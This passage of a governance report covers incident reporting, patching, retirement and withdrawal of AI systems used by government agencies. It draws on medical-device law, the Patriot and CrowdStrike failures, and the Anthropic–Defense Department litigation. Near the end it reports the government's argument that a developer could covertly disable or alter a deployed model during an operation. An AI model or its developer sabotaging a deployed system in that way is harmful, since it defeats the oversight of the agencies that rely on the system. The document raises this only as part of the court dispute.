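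A patient therefore has to find a state-law duty that existed independently of the FDA's rule but requires nothing beyond it. From 2000, a Medtronic pump delivered pain medication into Richard Stengel's spine, and in 2005 a mass at the tip of the catheter left him paralysed. He sued, alleging that Medtronic had known of this danger and hadn't reported it to the FDA. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), all eleven judges on a federal appeals panel let the claim proceed. They found such a duty in Arizona law, which they read as requiring a manufacturer to warn, if necessary through a third party such as the FDA. Judge Watford added that Stengel would still have to prove that a report would have reached his doctors in time to help.

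Five years later, in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), Arizona's own supreme court rejected that reading of its law and found no state duty to send reports to an agency that has no obligation to pass them on to patients. Federal appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed on the question, so the answer depends on where the patient lives.

A claimant harmed by a government AI system would have a similar problem of proof. She would need to show that a report would have prompted the regulator to alert her agency, and that the agency would have pulled her file from the queue before she relapsed. But the developer couldn't invoke *Riegel*, because that decision rests on a particular statute and on 1,200 hours of review, and nobody has reviewed the claims model that way.

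This could change if a legislature requires approval for powerful models, because developers would then ask for the protection that device makers have. They would have a fair argument for protecting the design the regulator examined, but a poor one for protecting anything they learned later and didn't disclose, because the regulator's approval wouldn't have taken it into account. A statute could settle the matter by ending the protection for any injury that follows a missed report about the same danger. Judges would then not have to look for a parallel duty, the step that defeated the reasoning in *Stengel*.

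### What 480 AI incidents reveal

The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems hasn't started, so nobody can yet measure how well companies obey it. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried an indirect approach in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). They took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026 after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that didn't fit. They then used a program to search the descriptions for keywords suggesting monitoring, reporting, recall and so on, and to score each incident against the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

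In 77.1% of incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. It also found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents where the reporting rule would be relevant. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 456 of the 480 incidents. Of the 24 caught by the organisation's own monitoring, 87.5% at least partly met the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others.

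These numbers support only limited conclusions. The incidents took place before the high-risk duties applied, and some before the Act existed, so "non-compliance" means failing to meet a rule that did not yet bind anyone. A keyword search of news stories would miss a confidential report to a regulator. And a database built from public sources will mostly contain failures that became public.

The gap between 87.5% and 5.3% has another weakness. The program counted how an incident was detected as one of its signs of monitoring, so an incident caught by internal monitoring was likely to score well on monitoring almost by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and selection bias, and they list checking the automated scores against expert judgement as future work.

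Published accounts of AI failures seldom mention that anyone reported the failure to an authority. This is a reason to require regulators to publish at least the number of reports they receive, because otherwise even a well-run reporting system is invisible to researchers.

### When the customer is the government

Suppose a language model on an isolated military network translates intercepted phone calls. It confuses two place names in one dialect, and soldiers raid the wrong village. The developer can't see the prompt, the translation or the raid, so the first report has to come from the military unit. The developer can report only what the unit tells it and any faults it finds by testing its own copy of the model.

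Hardly anyone outside the department would have to be told about this. Article 73 doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. If the contract includes the defence clause and the clause covers the fault, the developer's report goes to the contracting officers, who work for the customer. They may well get the fault fixed, but the clause doesn't require them to tell the other agencies that use the model, and they have some reason not to publicise a bad purchase.

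Splitting the report into a technical part and a classified part would help. The technical part would explain that the model confuses place names in dialects with little written text, but it would omit the specific dialect because naming it might reveal whom the military listens to. The developer could then test for the error and warn its other customers. The classified part would describe the raid and go only to a recipient with the right clearances.

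Incidents that the agency itself caused are harder, because the agency would have to report itself. For example, a manager at the benefits agency might tell the claims model to ignore medical evidence more than two years old, and people with long illnesses would lose their place in the fast queue. Medical device law handles this problem by requiring both the hospital and the manufacturer to report incidents, including those caused by user error. Each knows that the other may file, so staying silent is riskier. The law also keeps the hospital's name from the public, so the hospital has less to lose by admitting a mistake.

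A developer that reports its own customer takes a bigger risk than a device maker does, because it may depend on that customer to renew its contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department won't have encouraged other developers to take that risk. Federal law protects many contractors' employees who disclose a serious danger to public safety to an inspector general or a member of Congress, but it protects their jobs, not the company's contract. The contract should therefore state that a required report is never a breach or a reason to refuse renewal.

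An agency may also have a legitimate reason to keep an incident quiet. If the translation fault became public before anyone fixed it, an enemy could use the confusing place names on purpose. That justifies delaying publication, but not the report itself. A rule could require a confidential report within 72 hours and a public summary after 90 days, and let someone outside the agency extend the 90 days for reasons given in writing.

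The remaining difficulty is who that outsider should be.

**A cleared regulator** would be a specialist body whose staff can read secret material. The United States already has something like it for nuclear weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's sites. The board investigates and makes recommendations, which the energy secretary must formally accept or reject. Because it can't order changes, decisions stay with elected officials, and this answers most of the sovereignty objection. A similar board for AI could compare reports from several agencies and notice a shared fault. It would need a new statute, a budget and scarce technical staff, all of which will take time to secure.

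Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, already have broad access to records and a duty to report to Congress, so one could investigate the raid or the manager's instruction now. But they are better at finding misconduct than at diagnosing a model, and each sees mainly their own department. Their independence is also limited. The defence secretary can block an investigation that touches on sensitive operations, though Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and the federal judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them.

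A legislative committee has more power than either, since it can summon officials and cut budgets, and some committees routinely handle secrets. But it has few technical staff and many other concerns, and a majority may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. It could make little use of individual fault reports and would do better with yearly totals, plus immediate notice whenever an official blocks an inquiry or extends a period of secrecy.

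The aviation model is the best of the four at getting people to report near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier, after the same misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976.

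The first agency to spot the multiple sclerosis fault would be in much the same position as the United crew, with nine other agencies still unaware of the problem. NASA removes names from the reports it receives before sharing what it learns. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An examiner or a military linguist could likewise report a bad output to a neutral body without accusing a superior or a supplier.

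Confidential reporting has two drawbacks. Once names are removed from a report, nobody can ask the reporter further questions, and in a classified unit of twelve people, everyone may guess who wrote it anyway. Confidential reporting also can't replace mandatory reports of actual harm, because it would let an agency learn from a wrongful raid without being held accountable for it.

For classified systems, the most workable arrangement at present is to send mandatory reports to the department's inspector general and near misses to a confidential channel outside the chain of command. The developer would receive the technical half of each. Once several departments run the same few models, a board with security clearance would be a better recipient than the inspector general, because the faults worth catching will be the ones the departments share. The benefits agency needs less secrecy, so its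 reports can go to a civilian regulator that publishes them with the claimants' details removed. A state office running the same model can then look up the fault.

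## Patches, updates and replaced models

After someone reports a fault, the developer usually has to change the system, and acting too slowly or too quickly can cause harm. In 1991, 28 American soldiers died while software that might have protected them was still being delivered. In 2024, a security company's faulty update disrupted air travel and forced hospitals to cancel appointments.

### Four kinds of change

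A security patch closes a hole that an intruder could use, for instance in the software examiners use to upload medical files. It should not change the model's answers. A behaviour correction changes those answers on purpose, for example so that claims from people with multiple sclerosis go to the right queue. A new model version will probably treat many files differently, including files nobody complained about. When the developer retires an older model, the agency loses access to it and has to move to another one, even if the old one worked well.

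An agency might reasonably install a security patch the same day but spend a month testing a new version. Developers can also change a system without altering the model, by rewriting its standing instructions or adjusting a filter. Such a change may not get a version number, but it can affect how the system handles thousands of files.

### Why models are hard to patch

When ordinary software misreads a date, a programmer can find the lines that read dates, rewrite them and check whatever depends on them. A language model has no separate lines of code for a subject such as multiple sclerosis. Its answers about the disease depend on billions of numbers that also determine its answers about everything else. The developer usually corrects the model by training it further on better examples, which changes numbers that other answers rely on. The model can lose old abilities this way, a problem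 researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) notes that retraining on all the old and new data reduces the problem.

Suppose the developer retrains the claims model and the multiple sclerosis fault disappears. An agency with 40,000 claims a year had been misplacing 80 of its 400 multiple sclerosis files, so it gains 80 correct decisions. But if the same training makes the model half a percentage point less accurate on the other 39,600 files, it misplaces 198 more of those. The agency then has 118 more misplaced files a year and may be worse off, even though the patch fixed the original fault.

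A small change to a model may still need extensive testing. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use one third of the original training computation as the threshold for a major modification. Afdideh and colleagues cite the objection that this threshold could miss techniques that need little computation but can change behaviour substantially, such as editing a stored fact or steering the model's internal signals as it runs.

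Testing can take fairly little work if the agency runs the same old files through both versions, because examiners need to reread only the files for which the two versions give different results. If that is 2.5% of last year's 40,000 claims, they have 1,000 files to read, and five examiners who each read 20 a day would finish in ten working days.

The quickest remedy is often to add a rule in ordinary code, without changing the model. For example, the agency can have the rule send every file mentioning multiple sclerosis to an examiner. Such a rule is easy to test and remove, and it gives the developer time to retrain the model properly.

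### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its designers expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles for the first time and generally kept it at fixed sites.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the computer handled time. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply that it lost about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth it counted. In 100 hours it counted 3.6 million tenths:

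3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The timing error was large for a target moving at about two kilometres a second, the speed GAO's figures imply. After detecting a possible Scud, the radar calculates a "range gate", the area of sky where it should look next, and ignores everything outside it. The error moved the gate away from the missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
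|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

American commanders had portable recorders that could have revealed the drift, but didn't use them because they feared this might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February 1991 the office that maintained the Patriot's software received their data, which showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would take 20 hours at a steady 2.5% an hour. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to calculate this limit, because they assumed that other crews never ran the system for eight hours at a stretch.

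They did correct the software and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was coming. They did not say how long was too long. By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for over 100 hours. It failed to track a Scud that hit an Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

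Army documents released to the Associated Press differ from GAO's account on some points. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the software tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it at Alpha Battery until after the attack. The dates may be compatible, since the tape could have reached the country two days before it reached Dhahran. The newspaper also reports that technicians sent no alert to crews, which is harder to reconcile with GAO's account of the message on 21 February. The crew did not learn a safe limit in either account. Army investigators considered the software fault the most likely explanation but thought nobody would ever know the exact cause for certain.

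A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so the most useful thing the Army could have sent was one sentence telling crews to restart every few hours. It could have sent that two weeks before the attack. The software had to be moved by air and ground through a war zone, and installing it then took an hour or two of downtime. A developer that finds the multiple sclerosis fault should likewise tell agencies at once to send those files to an examiner, and work on the patch afterwards. A notice that the model "may underperform on some complex conditions" would repeat the Army's mistake. For isolated networks, the developer should also count a patch as late until the agency is running it, however early it was released.

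### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines a configuration file that made them crash, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The outage took television stations off air and disrupted flights and hospitals, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but recovery took much longer. Ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connected to its service was about 99% of the earlier level.

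CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a new detection feature that was defined with 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the test files and the first updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never read it. The July file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

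CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its main program, but not on files it classed as configuration data rather than code. It also did not release those files in stages. It now sends them to a small group first, widens the release if nothing goes wrong, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. An AI developer that treats new instructions or filters as settings runs the same risk CrowdStrike did.

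Staged release would help less with the claims model, because a misplaced file is harder to notice than a crash. If an agency sent a tenth of its claims through a new version first, that version would handle about 77 files a week, and on average fewer than one would be from a person with multiple sclerosis. So the agency has to do most of its checking before release.

### What device makers can settle in advance

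A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety. That would be slow for a model retrained every few months. Since December 2022, 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4 has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: a list of specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2025 edition keeps this structure. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not implement the update.

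The FDA gives the hypothetical example of an alarm for intensive care patients. The manufacturer may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still catches enough real emergencies. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they start, the manufacturer can't add that claim without a new review, because its plan didn't cover it. In another example, a maker of ventilator software retrains its model as its plan allows, but needs a new review because it judges the results against a different standard from the one in the plan.

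The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose the claims model starts at 90% accuracy and the plan allows a loss of one percentage point. If the agency compared each update only with the previous version, three updates that each lost 0.9 points would all pass, and accuracy would fall to 87.3%. The second update would fail if the agency also compared it with the original, because the total loss would be 1.8 points.

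These plans work only if reviewers get enough detail to judge them. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that companies' submissions persistently lacked transparency and left out technical information. An agency that borrows the idea should therefore ask to see the tests as well as the promises.

### Silent fixes and security holes

If the developer corrects the multiple sclerosis fault in a routine update and tells nobody, new files will go to the right queue, but examiners will have no reason to look for people already waiting in the wrong one. The GSA's seven-day notice wouldn't help, because it covers changes that make a model worse.

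US medical device law addresses fixes made without notice. Under eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must report the correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it. The manufacturer must explain what prompted the correction, list any injuries and everyone who received the device, and attach whatever it told those recipients.

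eCFR's *General Provisions* define a correction broadly enough to include modifying a device where it stands, as a software patch does. Manufacturers need not report a change that merely improves performance, which gives them a reason to describe a repair as an improvement. However, a "risk to health" includes temporary and reversible harm, so a company would struggle to describe the repair of a dangerous fault that way.

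Security holes in medical devices have a separate rule. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities. They must patch known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. These two schedules make sense for AI as well, since an agency can't retest its whole system every week but shouldn't wait three months for an urgent fix while intruders copy medical files.

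Manufacturers must also give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components. An agency with a similar list for an integrator's claims software would know which language model the software contains and would recognise a public warning about that model as relevant.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) applies a similar idea to most hardware and software. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to stop using the product sooner (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). The full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

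The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or that a severe incident has affected a product's security, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that one online form reaches both the agency and the national response teams wherever the product is available. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notification. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, so the reporting deadlines don't require a fix by any particular date.

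The Act excludes products that companies develop or modify exclusively for national security or defence, and products designed specifically to process classified information. It still applies to ordinary office software that an army buys, but a developer that builds a model specially for that army has no obligations under it. The Act also deals only with security, so it would cover a hacker's changes to the claims model's answers but not the model's own errors about multiple sclerosis.

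### A change plan for the claims model

A benefits agency could write its own version of the FDA's plan into its contract. The details below are invented, but an agency of this size could manage them.

| Change | Test before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the model alone | 1,000 old files go to the same queues as before | The agency's security officer, within two working days |
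| Retraining to correct a fault with one illness | Pass marks for that illness and for overall accuracy | The agency's head of claims |
| Successor model | The same pass marks for every common illness, and a 30-day trial alongside the old model | The head of claims, after an outside expert reviews the results |
| New source of data, new use, or new threshold for the fast queue | Not allowed under the plan | The agency's leadership, after a fresh review |

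For the multiple sclerosis correction, the agency sets aside 200 old files from people with the disease. The old model misplaced a fifth of such files, and the agency wants to be 95% confident that the new rate is below a tenth. The retrained model passes if it misplaces no more than 12 of the 200. The developer must never see these files, because it could train the model on them and make the result nearly meaningless. Overall accuracy may not fall more than one point below that of either the original or the latest version. Examiners also check the files that the old and new models place differently, looking for signs that the new model is less accurate for another illness.

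The agency, rather than the developer, approves the change because the developer has an interest in declaring its own fault fixed. Changing the threshold for the fast queue is a policy choice, so it falls outside the plan even if the developer presents it as a technical adjustment.

The old version stays available for 60 days. If a weekly random sample shows twice the usual share of misplaced files, the supervisor on duty can switch back without asking the developer. Switching back would also restore the fault with multiple sclerosis files, so the rule sending them to an examiner must be reinstated at the same time. If the developer hosts the model, the contract must require it to keep the old version running.

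Once the new version passes, the agency reruns all waiting claims through it. This is the most important step in the plan for people already in the wrong queue. The FDA asks device makers whether they will do the equivalent with old patient data.

### When the agency declines a patch

An agency can have good reasons to decline an update. A Patriot crew had to shut down its system for at least an hour to install new software, which no commander would want to do during an attack. The developer should explain the danger, suggest a workaround, and keep a written record of the refusal so that nobody can later dispute what the agency knew.

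It is harder to say how long the developer must support the version the agency kept. If ten agencies stay on ten different versions, the developer has to build and test every security patch ten times. CrowdStrike's practice with its main program suggests a reasonable limit. The developer would support the current version and the two before it at the normal price, and an agency that wants to keep an older version would pay for the extra work.

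Who decides whether to install a patch should also depend on the kind of patch. If several agencies share a hosted service, one agency's refusal of a security patch could expose the others' medical files. The developer may then insist on the patch, or move that agency to a separate copy at the agency's expense. A patch that corrects the system's behaviour mainly affects the agency's own claimants, so the agency should have the final say, especially as some governments see a supplier's power to update as a power to interfere.

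### How much notice before a model retires

Anthropic retired a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after giving 61 days' notice. The version's name includes the date 29 September 2025, so it lasted about 14 months, which is shorter than many government contracts. The Cyber Resilience Act's five-year support period probably wouldn't keep such a model available, because it covers security fixes, not access to a particular version.

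The 61 days included about 40 working days, allowing for US federal holidays. The estimate below shows how a benefits agency with its test files ready might use them.

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Get access to the successor and check its security | 5 |
| Run last year's claims through both models and read 1,000 disagreements | 12 |
| Approve the change | 5 |
| Move claims over in stages | 10 |
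| **Total if the successor passes** | **32** |
| Developer corrects a fault and the agency tests again | 22 |
| **Total if it fails the first test** | **54** |

So 61 days is enough if everything goes well, but not if the first test finds a problem. An agency that has to collect its test files first, or buys through an integrator that passes the notice on a week late, could run out of time even if the replacement model works well. A 30-day trial alongside the old model takes about 20 working days, so an agency would have no slack left even if it did its comparison during the trial. Four months' notice would be more realistic for a model that determines how long people wait for money.

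Developers can fairly object that old models occupy expensive computers that newer ones could use. Instead of keeping every model running for everyone, developers could charge agencies to keep an old one for a few extra months. Retirement is less urgent on an isolated network such as Claude Gov's, where the developer can't shut down the deployed copy. The agency would still need to know when support ends.

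Testing tools can disappear too. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers use to test models, to shut down on the same day Anthropic retired its model. An agency that had built its tests there would have had to rebuild them while evaluating a replacement model. Agencies should keep their test files and scoring methods on their own machines, in a form that works with any developer's model.

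## Withdrawing a system from a government

A developer may withdraw a model from an agency because it wants the computers for something newer, because the model is dangerous, because it objects to how the agency uses the model, or because a regulator orders it to stop. Claimants may wait just as long in every case, but what the developer can justifiably do depends on the reason. A dangerous fault can justify cutting off access overnight, but a planned retirement never does. If the developer objects to the use, people will also ask whether a supplier should have that power over a government.

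### What a recall involves

In US medical device law, a recall can mean correcting a product, such as with a software patch, as well as removing it, so a hospital might never stop using a recalled machine. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how much harm the product could do. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Class | The FDA's test | A comparable fault in the claims model |
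|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm | Claims that mention suicidal thoughts go to the back of the line |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Claims with handwritten letters wait an extra week |
| III | Harm is unlikely | Reports show the wrong version number |

The multiple sclerosis fault falls near the border between the first two classes, and a regulator could defend either choice.

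Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. They know where their products are, and waiting for the government to act exposes them to seizures, injunctions and more lawsuits. The FDA can compel a medical device recall under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but rarely does. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm. It then orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it, and offers the company a hearing within ten days. It can order a recall only after these steps.

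Even when the FDA can order a recall of a medical device, it can't make the company take devices back from individual patients. It also can't order a recall from hospitals if it decides that removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it there. American courts have mostly refused to order recalls on their own authority, so the statute that sets these limits is one of the few US laws on how to weigh the danger of keeping a product against the danger of losing it.

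### Philips and the missing replacements

Philips put sound-absorbing foam in millions of breathing machines. The foam could break down, and users could then inhale particles or gases from it. Most of the machines treated sleep apnoea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep, but some were ventilators that kept people alive.

Philips announced a recall in June 2021. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette later found that the company had received more than 3,700 complaints about the foam over the previous eleven years. Between 2011 and April 2021, the FDA received only 30 reports that Philips had linked to the foam. By January 2024, it had received more than 116,000. Publicity encourages people to report, and a report doesn't prove that the foam hurt anyone. Philips says its later tests found serious harm unlikely, though the FDA considered those tests inadequate.

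Philips told people with sleep apnoea to stop using their machines and talk to a doctor, but told ventilator patients not to stop without medical advice. That was sensible, because a ventilator patient can't safely go without one. But Philips had too few replacements, and many people waited a year or more for one. Some bought another machine, some went untreated and some kept using the old one. In March 2022 the FDA ordered the company to notify patients properly, because many still hadn't heard about the recall.

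In April 2024 a federal court approved a consent decree, an agreement that a judge can enforce. It barred the company from selling most new sleep apnoea machines in the United States until it had fixed its quality controls, but required the company to keep replacing or refunding the recalled ones. An AI developer that leaves the government market should likewise expect to be held to its duties towards existing users.

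### The leads that stayed in

Sprint Fidelis was a lead, a thin wire that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some leads fractured, which could cause a series of painful, needless shocks or prevent a shock that the patient needed. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, when about 268,000 patients worldwide had one.

Medtronic and its medical advisers recommended against removing leads that still worked. Scar tissue attaches a lead to the vein and the heart, and pulling the lead out can tear both. In 2009 Medtronic reported 13 deaths that might be connected with the leads, four of them after attempts to remove a lead. The company also released software that doctors could load into implanted defibrillators to give earlier warning of a fracture. Most patients kept their leads, even though the FDA classified the recall as Class I.

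A similar comparison shows that switching off the benefits agency's model would hurt far more people than the fault does. The agency receives about 160 claims each working day and an examiner can review 20 a day, so it would need eight examiners to replace the model. If only two are free, the agency falls behind by 120 files a day, and after four weeks 2,400 people are waiting for someone to look at their claim. Keeping the model and sending every multiple sclerosis file to an examiner would add fewer than two files a day to the examiners' work.

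This reasoning holds only if the fault is confined to an identifiable group of files. If an intruder has altered the model, or the model misplaces files unpredictably, the agency cannot tell which files to set aside. It should then stop using the model, even with only two examiners available, and have them start with the claimants who seem most seriously ill.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) covers 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls) and delayed or lost function (44). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

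Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning tests on real patients or their data. This fits the idea that buyers end up testing a device when the seller hasn't. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. The study suggests that investor pressure to launch quickly may be partly responsible. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers, who find more faults. The 6% recall rate doesn't show that the remaining devices were safe, because a low count can also mean that nobody is looking for faults.

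If an AI system is most likely to need correcting in its first year, the agency should keep its old process running alongside the new one during that year.

### Leaving for business reasons

A developer that retires a model or stops selling to governments has usually done nothing wrong. Companies often close product lines, and an agency that wants ten years of service can pay for a ten-year contract. But the developer knows its plans months before the agency does, and no emergency forces it to act suddenly. It therefore owes the agency help with moving the data and enough notice to test a replacement, which is about four months for the claims model.

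Bankruptcy is harder, because a company that has run out of money can't keep its promises. An agency can prepare by having a third party hold a copy of the model and release it if the developer fails. The agency would still need someone able to run the copy, and nobody would be training a better one. The copy might be enough to sort claims for a year while the agency finds another supplier, but it would be much less useful for software that has to keep up with new cyberattacks.

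### The demand for "any lawful use"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is the best-documented case of a supplier and a government disagreeing over how the government may use a model. The government stopped using Claude because Anthropic refused a new contract term, not because Anthropic withdrew the model.

Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department knew about both prohibitions when it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

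In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably. For the one on surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address.

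The first reason is about what Claude is fit for, like the label on a medical device. The department could test Claude and decide whether Amodei was right. Testing can't settle the second reason, which is an objection to what the government might do with a model that works well.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both essential to the government and too dangerous for it to keep.

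Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed that wider ban.

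Some civilian agencies cut off Claude that same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and the General Services Administration suspended it on the platform that the GSA runs for other agencies. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department should have done that work before anyone ordered a withdrawal.

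Trump also warned Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out or face civil and criminal consequences. The threat was probably unnecessary, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Even during this dispute, both sides assumed that a departing supplier should help its customer make an orderly transition.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) stressed the difference in its appeal brief, and much of the outcome turned on it.

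| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | A list that includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

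The main analysis behind the California designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company has no access to deployed copies, but argued that a future model might contain hidden changes. Judge Lin answered that the department tests each new model for its planned uses and decides when to deploy it. The government offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate.

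By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" planning sabotage, and that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures.

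The government's other actions hurt its case. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a contract. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation during the case. Krumins and Ligon quote the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Judge Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic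 risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

In September, Judge Katsas wrote for himself and Rao. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he read the 2018 statute to cover the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its function. The definition did not require bad motives, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote kill switch didn't help its case, because the company shapes each new version through training and the department can't keep using AI systems that are "trapped in amber".

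Katsas also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings differ more over the government's motives than over the meaning of the law.

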